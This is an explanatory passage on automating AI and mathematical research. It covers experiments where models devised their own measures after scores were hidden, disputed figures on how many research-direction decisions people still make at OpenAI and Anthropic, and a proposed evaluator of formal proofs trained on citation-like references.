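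Jaffe and Sherburn estimated how much a ready-made measure helps by hiding the scores in four of their tasks, so that the models had to devise their own tests. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's also fell by more than half. With only four tasks, these falls could be due to chance. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see the scores. But both models built their own tests in almost every run, and Opus 5 often used public data that matched its guess about what the hidden score measured. Models can therefore do part of the work of creating a measure themselves.

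It is uncertain how far people still set the direction of AI research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI set priorities and assess results, and that staff rarely used agents for high-level planning between January and August 2026. But according to The Decoder, Anthropic says that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. Both companies are describing themselves, and they may be counting different things. The percentage of decisions people make is also a poor measure of their influence, since one choice of research goal can determine hundreds of later choices about experiments.

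People also decide which results matter, and a system could learn from their choices. In a library of formal proofs, each new proof refers to the definitions and theorems it uses. An evaluator could learn from these references which results other mathematicians find useful, much as Scientific Judge learned from citations. If it ranked only theorems that a checker had already confirmed, its mistakes might waste readers' time but could not let a false result through. Like citations, these references would favour subjects that many people already work on, and the evaluator would have little evidence for judging a theorem that started a new field.
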